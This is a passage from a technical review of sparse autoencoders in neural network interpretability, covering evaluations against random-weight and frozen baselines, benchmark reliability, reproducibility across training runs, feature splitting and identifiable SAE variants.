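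On this account, the neurons and Gorton's latents all respond to sections of the same loop, and the "missing" detectors were missing only from a list people had drawn up. The pattern that repeats twice per turn is the same for opposite orientations, and Fel and colleagues think some curve neurons respond to it. If the double-curve neuron is one of them, the third latent may reflect the network's own encoding rather than an SAE error. The single block is also inconclusive, because its 16 dimensions can hold a loop whether or not later layers treat orientation as one variable.

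## Language models, where no answer key exists

In chess, Othello and formal grammars, researchers can check latents against known variables, although a network need not use those variables. General text has no known set of variables, so researchers have judged SAEs trained on language models indirectly, mostly by whether the latents make sense to people and affect the model's output as their labels suggest. Since 2025, control experiments with random components have cast doubt on much of this evidence.

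### One latent in detail

Bricken and colleagues chose a small language model, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. It probably has fewer features than a large model, and each latent affects its output almost linearly, which makes the effect easy to calculate. They trained L1 SAEs on 8 billion activations, with widths from 512 to 131,072, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely.

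"Towards Monosemanticity" reports trying stronger methods of dictionary learning but preferring SAEs, partly because SAEs can handle very large datasets and partly out of concern that a stronger method might find features the model itself can't access. Finding the best sparse code exactly is a very hard computation that a network surely doesn't perform, whereas an SAE's encoder closely resembles an MLP layer. If this concern is right, the amortisation gap is less of a flaw than it seems, because features the encoder can't recover may also be inaccessible to the next layer.

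One latent, number 3450, seemed to respond to Arabic script. A test of this scored each token by how much more likely it is in Arabic script than in text generally. Tokens that scored as Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. That share was 25% where the latent barely fired and 98% where it fired strongly.

The latent stayed off on five examples of the Arabic prefix "al-" ("the"), and another latent for Arabic script fired in exactly those places. This resembles the "starts with S" latent that stayed off on "short".

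SAEs are trained only on activations, so a sensible effect on the model's output is independent evidence. When Bricken and colleagues set the latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. When they gave the model a prompt listing the numbers 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value, the model produced text that fitted the label.

No single neuron was equivalent to the latent. The most similar one responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and the latent's direction had a weight of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons.

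Bricken and colleagues then trained a second transformer on the same text from a different random start, and trained an SAE on its activations. One latent in the new SAE had activations that correlated at 0.91 with those of the Arabic latent. Latents for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing data as text) also had close matches, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.92. They had picked these four latents because they were easy to test, so the matches are little evidence about the typical latent.

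### The typical latent

For a broader test, one member of the team rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The ratings covered 412 samples from 162 latents and neurons. The samples were spread evenly from weak to strong firing because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single concept if one sees only their strongest examples. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 meant that the label fitted quite well, and 0 meant that the rater could not guess what the neuron represented.

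This is a large difference, even allowing for the single rater. But superposition predicts that neurons are mixtures of features, so a dictionary can be much better than neurons and still be wrong. The labels also fitted weak activations less well than strong ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest this could happen if a latent points in a slightly different direction from the feature they wanted to find.

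Typical latents matched the second model less closely. The median correlation between a latent and its closest counterpart was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Bricken and colleagues read this result as a sign that features exist beyond individual models, though they took no position on whether models really consist of features.

The match makes it unlikely that the latents are accidents of one training run. It is weaker evidence that they are correct, because both models learned from the same text and both SAEs minimized the same kind of loss. Two SAEs trained on the artificial colours and shapes could well agree on a latent for "red triangle", even though the true features are "red" and "triangle".

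Huben and colleagues stated that their goal was to recover the true features. They assumed that activations are sparse sums of unknown "ground truth network features" and wanted a dictionary with a direction close to each one. They trained SAEs mainly on the residual stream of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The residual stream is the vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output.

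They had no list of these features to compare with, so they used an automated interpretability score:

1. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a description of what they have in common.
2. A language model uses the description to predict how strongly the latent fires on other passages.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

The first five latents in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57. A latent described as "legal terms and court case references" scored only 0.19. On average, latents in the early layers scored much higher than neurons, random directions, and the components found by PCA and ICA. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last. Huben and colleagues could not tell whether SAEs work less well there or whether later features are just harder to describe from the text that activates them.

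They also tested latents on a task where the model has to pick the right name. They copied latents from a sentence with a different name into the original and measured how close the model's output came to the output for the new name. Getting equally close took fewer changes with latents than with principal components, and a dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty had no such advantage. The result supports using sparsity to find useful units, but the comparison was again with alternatives that nobody expected to be the true features.

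### Large models and missing boroughs

In 2024 Anthropic applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models at the time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) showed that the method still produced interpretable latents at this size. The largest SAE had 34 million latents, but only about 12 million were alive.

The best-known latent fires most strongly on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, and Anthropic briefly offered a version of Claude with this latent turned up. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* welcomes such interventions but objects to naming the latent after the bridge, because most of the text on which it fires has nothing to do with the bridge. If a latent fires strongly on 100 tokens about the bridge and weakly on 900 unrelated tokens, anyone who looks only at the 20 strongest examples will wrongly conclude that it fires only on the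 bridge.

Templeton and colleagues also tested whether the dictionary was complete, using the boroughs of London. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32 when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them. But the researchers found latents in their largest SAE for only about 60% of the boroughs.

This is one of the few tests on a large model that comes close to having an answer key, since the model can name every borough. The model may represent some boroughs as combinations of more general features, so the test doesn't prove that 13 features are missing. But if each borough does have its own direction, an SAE with 12 million working latents missed more than a third of a short and fairly ordinary list. SAEs trained on artificial data similarly recovered common features and missed rare ones.

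OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of its latents were dead. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs contain features that people would expect a good dictionary to have, such as sentiment or the language of a text. They collected 61 datasets with yes-or-no labels. For each dataset, they trained a simple classifier on every latent separately and kept the one with the lowest error, given by

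min over i, w and b of the average of −y log σ(wzᵢ + b) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(wzᵢ + b))

Here y is the label (1 or 0), zᵢ is the value of latent i before the rule that switches latents off, w and b are the classifier's weight and bias, and σ turns a number into a probability. The result is near zero if one latent separates the two classes almost perfectly, and 0.69 if the classes are equally common and no latent carries information about the label.

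Wider SAEs generally did better on this test. The SAEs for GPT-4 also improved during training, which did not use the labels, and they scored better than the individual coordinates of the residual stream. This is good evidence that training moves latents towards concepts people recognize. But part of the gain from width may come from having more latents to choose from. Gao and colleagues add that the test relies on "strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural".

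Gao and colleagues were also wary of descriptions that are too broad. In an earlier study, one neuron fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the description "stop" scored highly because it covered every case in which the neuron fired. The score barely penalized the many other cases of "stop" where the neuron stayed off. This problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that many activations of their own latents, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning.

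Estimates of how much of GPT-4 the SAE captured depended heavily on the measure. Researchers usually replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and compare the drop in performance with the drop from replacing them with zeros. By this measure, the SAE preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. But replacing the residual stream with zeros hurts performance so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power.

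Researchers outside these companies can now also study large collections of SAEs, such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope and its 2025 successor, Gemma Scope 2. Shared SAEs make experiments easier to repeat, but they don't come with a list of true features either.

### Transformers with random weights

A score is evidence of learned features only if it is lower for a model that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues checked this in 2023 by shuffling the numbers within each of their transformer's weight matrices and training an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many latents fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on parts of code or mathematical text that seemed arbitrary to the researchers. They concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure than the text alone provides.

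Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on five versions of each Pythia model:

- the trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a model with random weights whose mean and variance matched those of the trained weights;
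- the same kind of random model, but with the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the input;
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of every token received a new random vector.

To score a latent, they gave a language model the latent's description and a text with some tokens marked. The language model had to predict whether the latent fired on the marked tokens. Random guessing would score 0.5.

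The random models often scored close to the trained model, especially at the largest sizes, while the control scored near 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower, which fits the earlier result from the one-layer transformer.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from the text. In all versions except the control, a token always enters the model as the same vector, even if that vector is random. A random matrix W also preserves sparse sums:

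x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … becomes Wx = a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂) + …

A linear transformation changes the features' directions without changing their strengths. If one colour is on at a time, the three rays in the plane remain three rays after almost any such transformation. Real transformers also contain nonlinear steps. In small experiments, random networks with such steps preserved the sparse structure or seemed to add to it, but Heap and colleagues leave open which of these two effects matters more in transformers.

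An SAE trained on a transformer with random weights may therefore describe the activations correctly. If they contain a direction for the token "file", a latent for "file" has recovered a real component, though not one the model learned. So the experiment shows that a high score is not enough to conclude that the model learned a feature, though it may still be evidence that the direction exists in the activations.

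The latents of trained and random models did differ in how widely their firing was spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured using entropy. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but stayed low in random models. High entropy alone doesn't show quality, because the control's latents, which nobody could explain, also had high entropy.

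Random networks did far worse in the chess experiments, where SAEs trained on them could barely reconstruct the board. Heap and colleagues explain that many concepts in language are rare and correspond to particular words, so even an untrained network receives them almost directly in its input. A chess position doesn't appear in any single move, so the network has to compute it. Comparisons with random networks are therefore most informative for features that are not already visible in the input.

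### SAEs with frozen random parts

Heap and colleagues randomized the language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model and randomized part of the SAE. Besides testing SAEs on artificial data, they trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** The dictionary directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when each latent should fire.
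- **Frozen encoder:** The weights that determine which inputs activate a latent are random and never change. The SAE learns only the firing thresholds and the dictionary directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** The dictionary directions start at random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder learns freely.

They compared the versions on three tests besides reconstruction. For interpretability, they had a language model use a latent's description to sort 100 passages into those that activate it and those that don't. For sparse probing, they picked the latent whose activation differs most between examples with and without a concept, such as a profession or a news topic, and measured how accurately a classifier could detect the concept from that latent alone. Guessing scores 0.5 on these two tests.

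The third test, causal editing, measures how well an edit can change one fact without changing others. For example, transferring some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still output French as the language spoken there. A training procedure selects the latents to transfer. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

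The best restricted version nearly matched the trained SAE on each of the three tests. The soft-frozen version scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE, and 0.73 for editing, compared with 0.72. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 for sparse probing, compared with 0.72. No single version did this well throughout, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs show:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
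|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs also learn less than people assume. After 5% of training, one SAE's explained variance had reached 0.80, close to its final 0.86, but most of its dictionary directions were still near their random starting points. They call this lazy training, meaning that many small adjustments lower the error without any latent learning a new direction. But their measurements of the directions cover only the first tenth of training, so they don't show how far the directions had moved by the end.

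### How random the baselines are

SAEs with frozen parts can still learn a lot. Interpretability and sparse probing scores depend only on when latents fire, and in two of the three versions the encoder, which determines when they fire, is fully trained. High scores for those two versions show that these tests don't measure the dictionary's directions, not that the whole SAE is random.

The frozen encoder is the harder test because its latents respond to random directions. Only about 30% of them had an interpretability score above 0.7. Its sparse probing score of 0.64 is 0.14 above guessing, while the trained SAE's score is 0.22 above guessing. The random encoder's results are still a useful warning, because with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

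The soft-frozen decoder is less restricted than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any latent is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. This applies to exact matches, but a latent can also move partway towards a feature. If it starts in direction w, it can end at

d = 0.8w + 0.6f

where f is any direction of length 1 perpendicular to w. Its cosine similarity with f is then 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.09. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn a substantial part of any feature.

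Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 with an arbitrary feature. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, sparse probing from 0.66 to 0.64, and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. The small losses in probing and editing show that these two tests depend little on the exact directions, though completely untrained directions might still do worse.

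The editing score should be compared with a different baseline, 0.5, because an edit that changes nothing fails on the intended fact but leaves all the others intact. The frozen decoder scored 0.55, barely above that baseline. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so we can learn little about either kind of SAE from the frozen versions' similar scores.

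The differences were also more consistent than "match" implies. Across layers, models and SAE types, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training runs per version, the remaining comparisons could easily have missed real differences.

Korznikov and colleagues consider the objection that SAEs may represent features in groups of latents rather than one by one. They reply that researchers label and steer individual latents, so a dictionary whose latents work only in groups would undermine the main uses of SAEs. They also tested classifiers that used five latents instead of one, and the best frozen SAEs came within 3% to 8% of the trained SAEs.

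### What a high score can still show

Both teams limit their conclusions to the tests. Heap and colleagues write that their result does not imply that SAEs on real models fail to learn meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a critique of evaluation rather than a verdict on SAEs. If a dictionary with partly random directions can score nearly as well as a trained one, the score doesn't show that the trained dictionary is correct, or that it is no better than the partly random one.

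Korznikov and colleagues overlook this second point when they conclude that TopK's advantage doesn't carry over to language models. TopK recovered far more true features than other SAEs in their artificial data, but on Gemma its frozen versions again scored close to the trained one. Because these tests can't detect recovery, the Gemma result can't show that TopK failed to recover true features there.

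Defenders of SAEs can point to more specific evidence, such as how latents affect the model's output. An SAE with a frozen random decoder could still have a latent that fires on Arabic script, since its encoder is trained, but there would be no particular reason for that latent's random direction to make Arabic tokens more likely. It is therefore harder to pass the checks on latent 3450 by chance than to get a good description score, although Bricken and colleagues ran those checks in detail on only a few latents.

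Trained SAEs have also outperformed random ones in tests with a better answer key. When the task was to pick the right name, Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs with frozen random directions gave much less control over the model's output than trained SAEs did. In chess, the random network failed almost completely. These results show that training can find something real, but they come from narrow tasks and don't measure what share of a large dictionary is correct.

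### An audit of the benchmarks

Researchers also use these tests to decide which new SAE design is better, usually with a collection called SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin examined six of its tests. Besides automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing (under the name RAVEL), these include:

- **sae-probes:** a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5 and a more careful way of training the classifiers.
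- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR):** This trains a classifier on biased data, such as examples in which all doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents most associated with gender are set to zero.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP):** This trains a classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions. It then removes the latents that matter most for one class and measures how much more that classifier suffers than the others.

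Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. He used the spread of the results to calculate how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to be reliable. He then trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs, three times each, to see whether the tests could distinguish them. Finally, he built versions of three tests for SynthSAEBench and compared the scores of 35 SAEs with their MCC, which measures how well the learned directions match the true ones.

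| Test | Smallest reliable difference | Tells similar SAEs apart | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.035 | No | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.004 | Slightly | Not tested separately |
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 | No | Not testable |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.004 | Slightly | Not testable |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.031 | No | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.086 | No | −0.64 |
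| TPP, 500 latents | 0.039 | No | 0.60 |

The first column also matters for interpreting the frozen baselines. The trained SAE and the frozen decoder differ by 0.03 in sparse probing, less than the 0.035 needed to trust a comparison of two single runs. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three training runs, which reduces the noise, but the test still can't resolve small differences.

SCR and TPP did worst. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell during training, so they ranked a barely trained SAE above a finished one. SCR fell for two of four SAEs even at its usual setting of 10 latents. At that setting, it also ranked 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above the oracle, which is correct by construction.

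TPP's correlation of 0.60 in the table is misleading. At TPP's usual setting of 10 latents, the correlation was −0.03. With 500 latents, it rose to 0.71 when the test used features so rare that the SAE wouldn't be expected to have latents for them. This suggests that TPP measures some kind of mixing between features. Chanin recommends against using either test.

The other tests can tell very different SAEs apart but often can't separate similar ones. Of 34 scores, only seven distinguished the Matryoshka SAEs by more than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On sparse probing with one latent, each of the three training seeds produced a different winner. A researcher who trains each design once and picks the one with the highest score may therefore be choosing by luck.

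Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six. He did not test it separately on artificial data, but sparse probing on that data ranked SAEs reasonably well by how closely their directions matched the true ones. However, its scores barely distinguished between SAEs when the classifier could use 16 latents to detect a single common feature. Almost every trained SAE then exceeded 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

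## Retraining and resizing the dictionary

Researchers can test an SAE without knowing the true features by training it twice on the same activations. Each run starts from different random weights, so the two can end with different dictionaries. If the activations have one true dictionary and SAEs find it, both runs should learn the same latents, though possibly in a different order.

Two SAEs can learn the same dictionary and both be wrong, because they can share an error that lowers the loss, such as the wrong pair of topics in the four-word documents. Disagreement is more informative, because at most one of two different dictionaries can be the true list of features.

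### Two runs that differ only in their starting weights

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M. Every run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. To compare two runs, they paired the latents one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it to the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees or less).

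42% of the latents met this standard. An earlier write-up by EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, gives 53% for the same set-up, so the exact share is uncertain. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Agreement between runs was lower when the SAEs were wider or had more active latents, and higher when training lasted longer. It was also higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs.

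Even with nine runs, about 35% of latents were absent from all eight other runs. If every latent had the same 58% chance of being absent from any other run, that figure would be only about 1%. Some latents therefore reappear reliably in other runs, while many almost never do.

Some of the latents without a partner were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted with 86.5% accuracy whether the latent fired on a passage. Its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss features that people would recognize.

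### Why another team found high agreement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Position*. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M and reported an agreement of 0.80. They measured agreement with the MCC, comparing two learned dictionaries instead of a learned and a true one.

The MCC is an average over pairs of features, so it can be much higher than the share of pairs that pass a similarity threshold. If half the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, the MCC would be 0.80, but only half the pairs would pass a threshold of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to match, which Song and colleagues did not.

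The choice of measure doesn't explain the whole difference, though. In the first version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported an average similarity of 0.72 for latents on which the encoder and decoder pairings agreed and 0.33 for the rest, so the overall average was below 0.72. Song and colleagues trained SAEs half as wide on a different part of the model, and picked the training settings that gave the highest agreement.

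Average similarity rose with firing frequency, from 0.51 for the latents that fired least often to 0.96 for those that fired most often. A language model also rated the similarity of paired latents' descriptions on a scale of 1 to 10. Its ratings averaged 8.3 for the pairs with the most similar directions and 1.7 for those with the least similar.

On artificial data, Song and colleagues could check whether agreement tracks the truth:

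| True features | Latents | Match with the true features | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the first row, the SAEs recovered the true features almost perfectly, but the spare latents differed between runs. Runs can therefore differ even if each one contains all the true features along with some surplus directions.

Agreement was lower than accuracy in both rows, and Song and colleagues propose using it in place of accuracy when the true features are unknown. But in these tests any feature was equally likely to occur with any other, so the tests left out the conditions that produce shared errors. In the hedging example with a single latent, every run would tilt the latent in the same way, so the runs would agree perfectly even though the direction was wrong.

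### Latents that come back and latents that don't

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured reproducibility latent by latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and counted how many of the other runs contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to a given latent's. They called a latent stable if it came back in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it did so in at most 5%. They also compared several types of SAE:

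| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |

L1 SAEs were the most reproducible but had the worst reconstruction. Song and colleagues instead found TopK SAEs more reproducible than L1 SAEs. They explain that many latents in their L1 SAEs hardly ever fired, which pulled down the average. L1 SAEs also learn compounds and show absorption, so their reproducibility doesn't show that they are more accurate.

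Unstable latents mattered less to the model. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents, but in only 11% of those of stable latents. One unstable latent, for example, was described as firing on words beginning with "Tor", while a typical stable latent fired on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

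The unstable latents of two runs rarely matched individually, but as a group they occupied much the same part of the activation space. The runs may have found the same region and divided it up differently. To test whether this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane, where sparse data may not be enough to identify the true directions. Nearly every run recovered the other 80 features, while the latents for the 20 crowded features recurred in about a quarter of the runs.

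The result supports the idea that crowded features are hard to pin down, but different axes in the same plane don't fully explain it. Four latents spaced evenly around a plane are enough to match every direction in it at a threshold of 0.7. The match rate was only a quarter, so the learned latents probably also pointed partly out of the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues present the mechanism as one possible cause of instability in language models.

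Their comparison with a random network is more favourable to SAEs. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, even though descriptions of the latents could still score well. Reproducibility therefore distinguishes trained models from random ones, which interpretability scores often fail to do. The collapse also weakens the suggestion that SAEs on random transformers recover a definite set of directions from the text, because separate runs should then have found the same set.

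The team also built a more reproducible SAE. They pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But this procedure favors latents that recur across runs, so it also keeps any errors that all the runs share.

### More data

Longer training reduces the disagreement but doesn't eliminate it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

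Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For Gemma-2-2B, the SAEs trained on less data came close to the reference in reconstruction, but most of their latents differed from the reference's. By the standard of Paulo and Belrose, a BatchTopK SAE shared 2% of its latents with the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. For an L1 SAE, the shares were 28% and 47%.

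Even these shares may be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matching latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. Runs with different starting weights would probably agree less.

Ghosh and colleagues also proved that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same dictionary as the data grow. The proof assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss and that only one dictionary attains it, and more data can't make either assumption true. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between retrained dictionaries to the many local optima of the SAE loss, which are solutions that no small change to the weights can improve.

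### Feature splitting

Changing an SAE's width changes the dictionary more systematically. Where a narrow SAE has one latent, a wider one often has several more specific latents, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 text in a narrow SAE and three in a wider one, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

Splitting lowers the reconstruction error without adding active latents. Suppose all base64 text activates a shared direction with strength 1, and each of the three kinds also activates a perpendicular direction of its own with strength 0.5. A single latent pointing at the average of the three leaves a squared error of

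0.5² × (1 − 1/3) ≈ 0.17

or about 13% of the activation's squared length. Three separate latents leave no error, and still only one fires at a time. In the extreme case, an SAE could have a latent for every distinct activation. It would reconstruct everything with one active latent and reveal nothing about how the activations are built.

### Moving latents between SAEs

Wider SAEs might only divide up what narrower ones already contain, or they might also add something new. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this by inserting latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one, a method they call SAE stitching. They trained eight L1 SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304.

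If the reconstruction error falls, the inserted latent carries information that the narrow SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it novel. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information already there, so the reconstruction now includes it twice. Such a latent has to replace its counterparts in the narrow SAE instead. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classed a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the narrow SAE was below 0.7, which predicted the effect on the error fairly well.

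By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest SAE were novel compared with the narrowest SAE, which had 768. One novel latent fired on the phrase "make sure", for which the narrowest SAE had no equivalent. Adding all the novel latents to the narrowest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, a little over half of the 18% difference between the two SAEs. The narrowest SAE was therefore missing some information as well as representing some of it coarsely.

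Starting weights can't explain much of this difference in Leask and colleagues' experiment. When they compared SAEs of the same width, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7, which is consistent with the high stability of L1 SAEs found elsewhere.

Some latents in wider SAEs each resembled several latents in the narrower one. Here two general latents had merged into a specific one, the opposite of splitting, as with the compounds of colours and shapes in artificial data.

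### Taking latents apart

If wide SAEs learn combinations, it should be possible to break their latents down. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their wide SAEs. The meta-SAE reconstructed each direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents.

A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test, a language model used descriptions of a latent's meta-latents to pick out that latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. Replacing them with their closest matches from that SAE made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

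This is good evidence that many latents in wide SAEs share parts with other latents, but it doesn't show that the meta-latents are the true parts. They explain only 55% of the variation in the decoder directions, so much of what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists may be in the remaining 45%. The meta-SAE is also an SAE, so it can make the same errors. It explained the latent for the Android operating system partly by a meta-latent for Californian cities, which may reflect where technology companies are based more than any component of the concept.

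Leask and colleagues define canonical units as a unique, complete set of features that can't be divided further. They conclude that SAEs don't find such a set at any width, because narrow SAEs miss some features and wide SAEs contain features that are combinations of others. They recommend trying several widths to find one that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models and didn't test very large SAEs.

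### Can a coarse and a fine description both be correct?

A defender of SAEs can reply that dictionaries of different widths needn't contradict each other. A token can be both part of base64 text and a digit in base64 text. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe feature discovery as dividing the activation space into categories that can be divided further. On this view, there is no single correct width, but each width could still give a correct description at its own level of detail.

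The reply works well for splitting, where the specific latents divide up the inputs of the general one. It doesn't cover "make sure", which the narrow SAE omitted. It is also less convincing for combinations. Separate latents for every coloured shape can describe every picture correctly, but they don't show that a blue square and a blue circle share a colour, and nobody could change the colour of every shape by adjusting one latent.

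The reply also requires that SAEs of the same width learn the same features, because otherwise there would be no definite description at that level of detail. L1 SAEs on GPT-2 come fairly close to meeting this requirement, but TopK SAEs do not, especially wide ones.

### The same dictionary with different codes

These comparisons mostly concern the dictionary directions, but someone who uses an SAE to explain a particular text relies on the code, meaning which latents fire and how strongly. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved that even a perfectly stable dictionary can permit different codes.

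For example, a dictionary could have three latents in a plane, pointing right, up, and diagonally between the two. The point (2, 1) is the sum of right at strength 2 and up at strength 1, but also of right at strength 1 and the diagonal at strength √2. Both codes are exact and use two latents, so two SAEs with this dictionary could activate different latents for the same point.

The uniqueness theorems for exact data exclude such cases by a condition on every small set of directions. Nelson and colleagues apply a condition only to sets that actually occur. They take any two inputs and collect all the latents that are on for at least one of them. If D is the matrix of those latents' directions, then for any list of strengths z,

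(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

with a small δ. This means that the latents must be nearly perpendicular to one another. In the example, strengths of 1 for right, 1 for up and −√2 for the diagonal add up to zero although ‖z‖² is 4, so the condition fails for every δ below 1.

Nelson and colleagues proved that if two SAEs meet this condition and reconstruct well, their dictionaries and codes must nearly agree, apart from order and sign. The proof also requires the latents to occur in varied combinations, which excludes any latent that fires only when another particular latent does. The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero only as the reconstruction error does, and SAEs trained on language models have substantial error.

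They then changed the TopK SAE in three ways:

- **Negative strengths:** The SAE keeps the k values that are largest in size, whatever their sign, so one latent can represent two opposite directions.
- **Overlap penalty:** The loss rises with the squared cosines between latents that are likely to fire on the same or similar inputs.
- **Longer encoder:** The encoder corrects its code over five steps instead of computing it in one.

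The identifiable SAE, or iSAE, has negative strengths and the overlap penalty. The version called iSAE-ME has the longer encoder as well. To compare the codes of two runs, Nelson and colleagues paired the latents and divided the number that were on in both runs by the number that were on in at least one. They used artificial data with 4,096 random features in 768 dimensions, activations from Pythia-160M, and activations from the vision model DINOv2:

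| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| TopK with negative strengths | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
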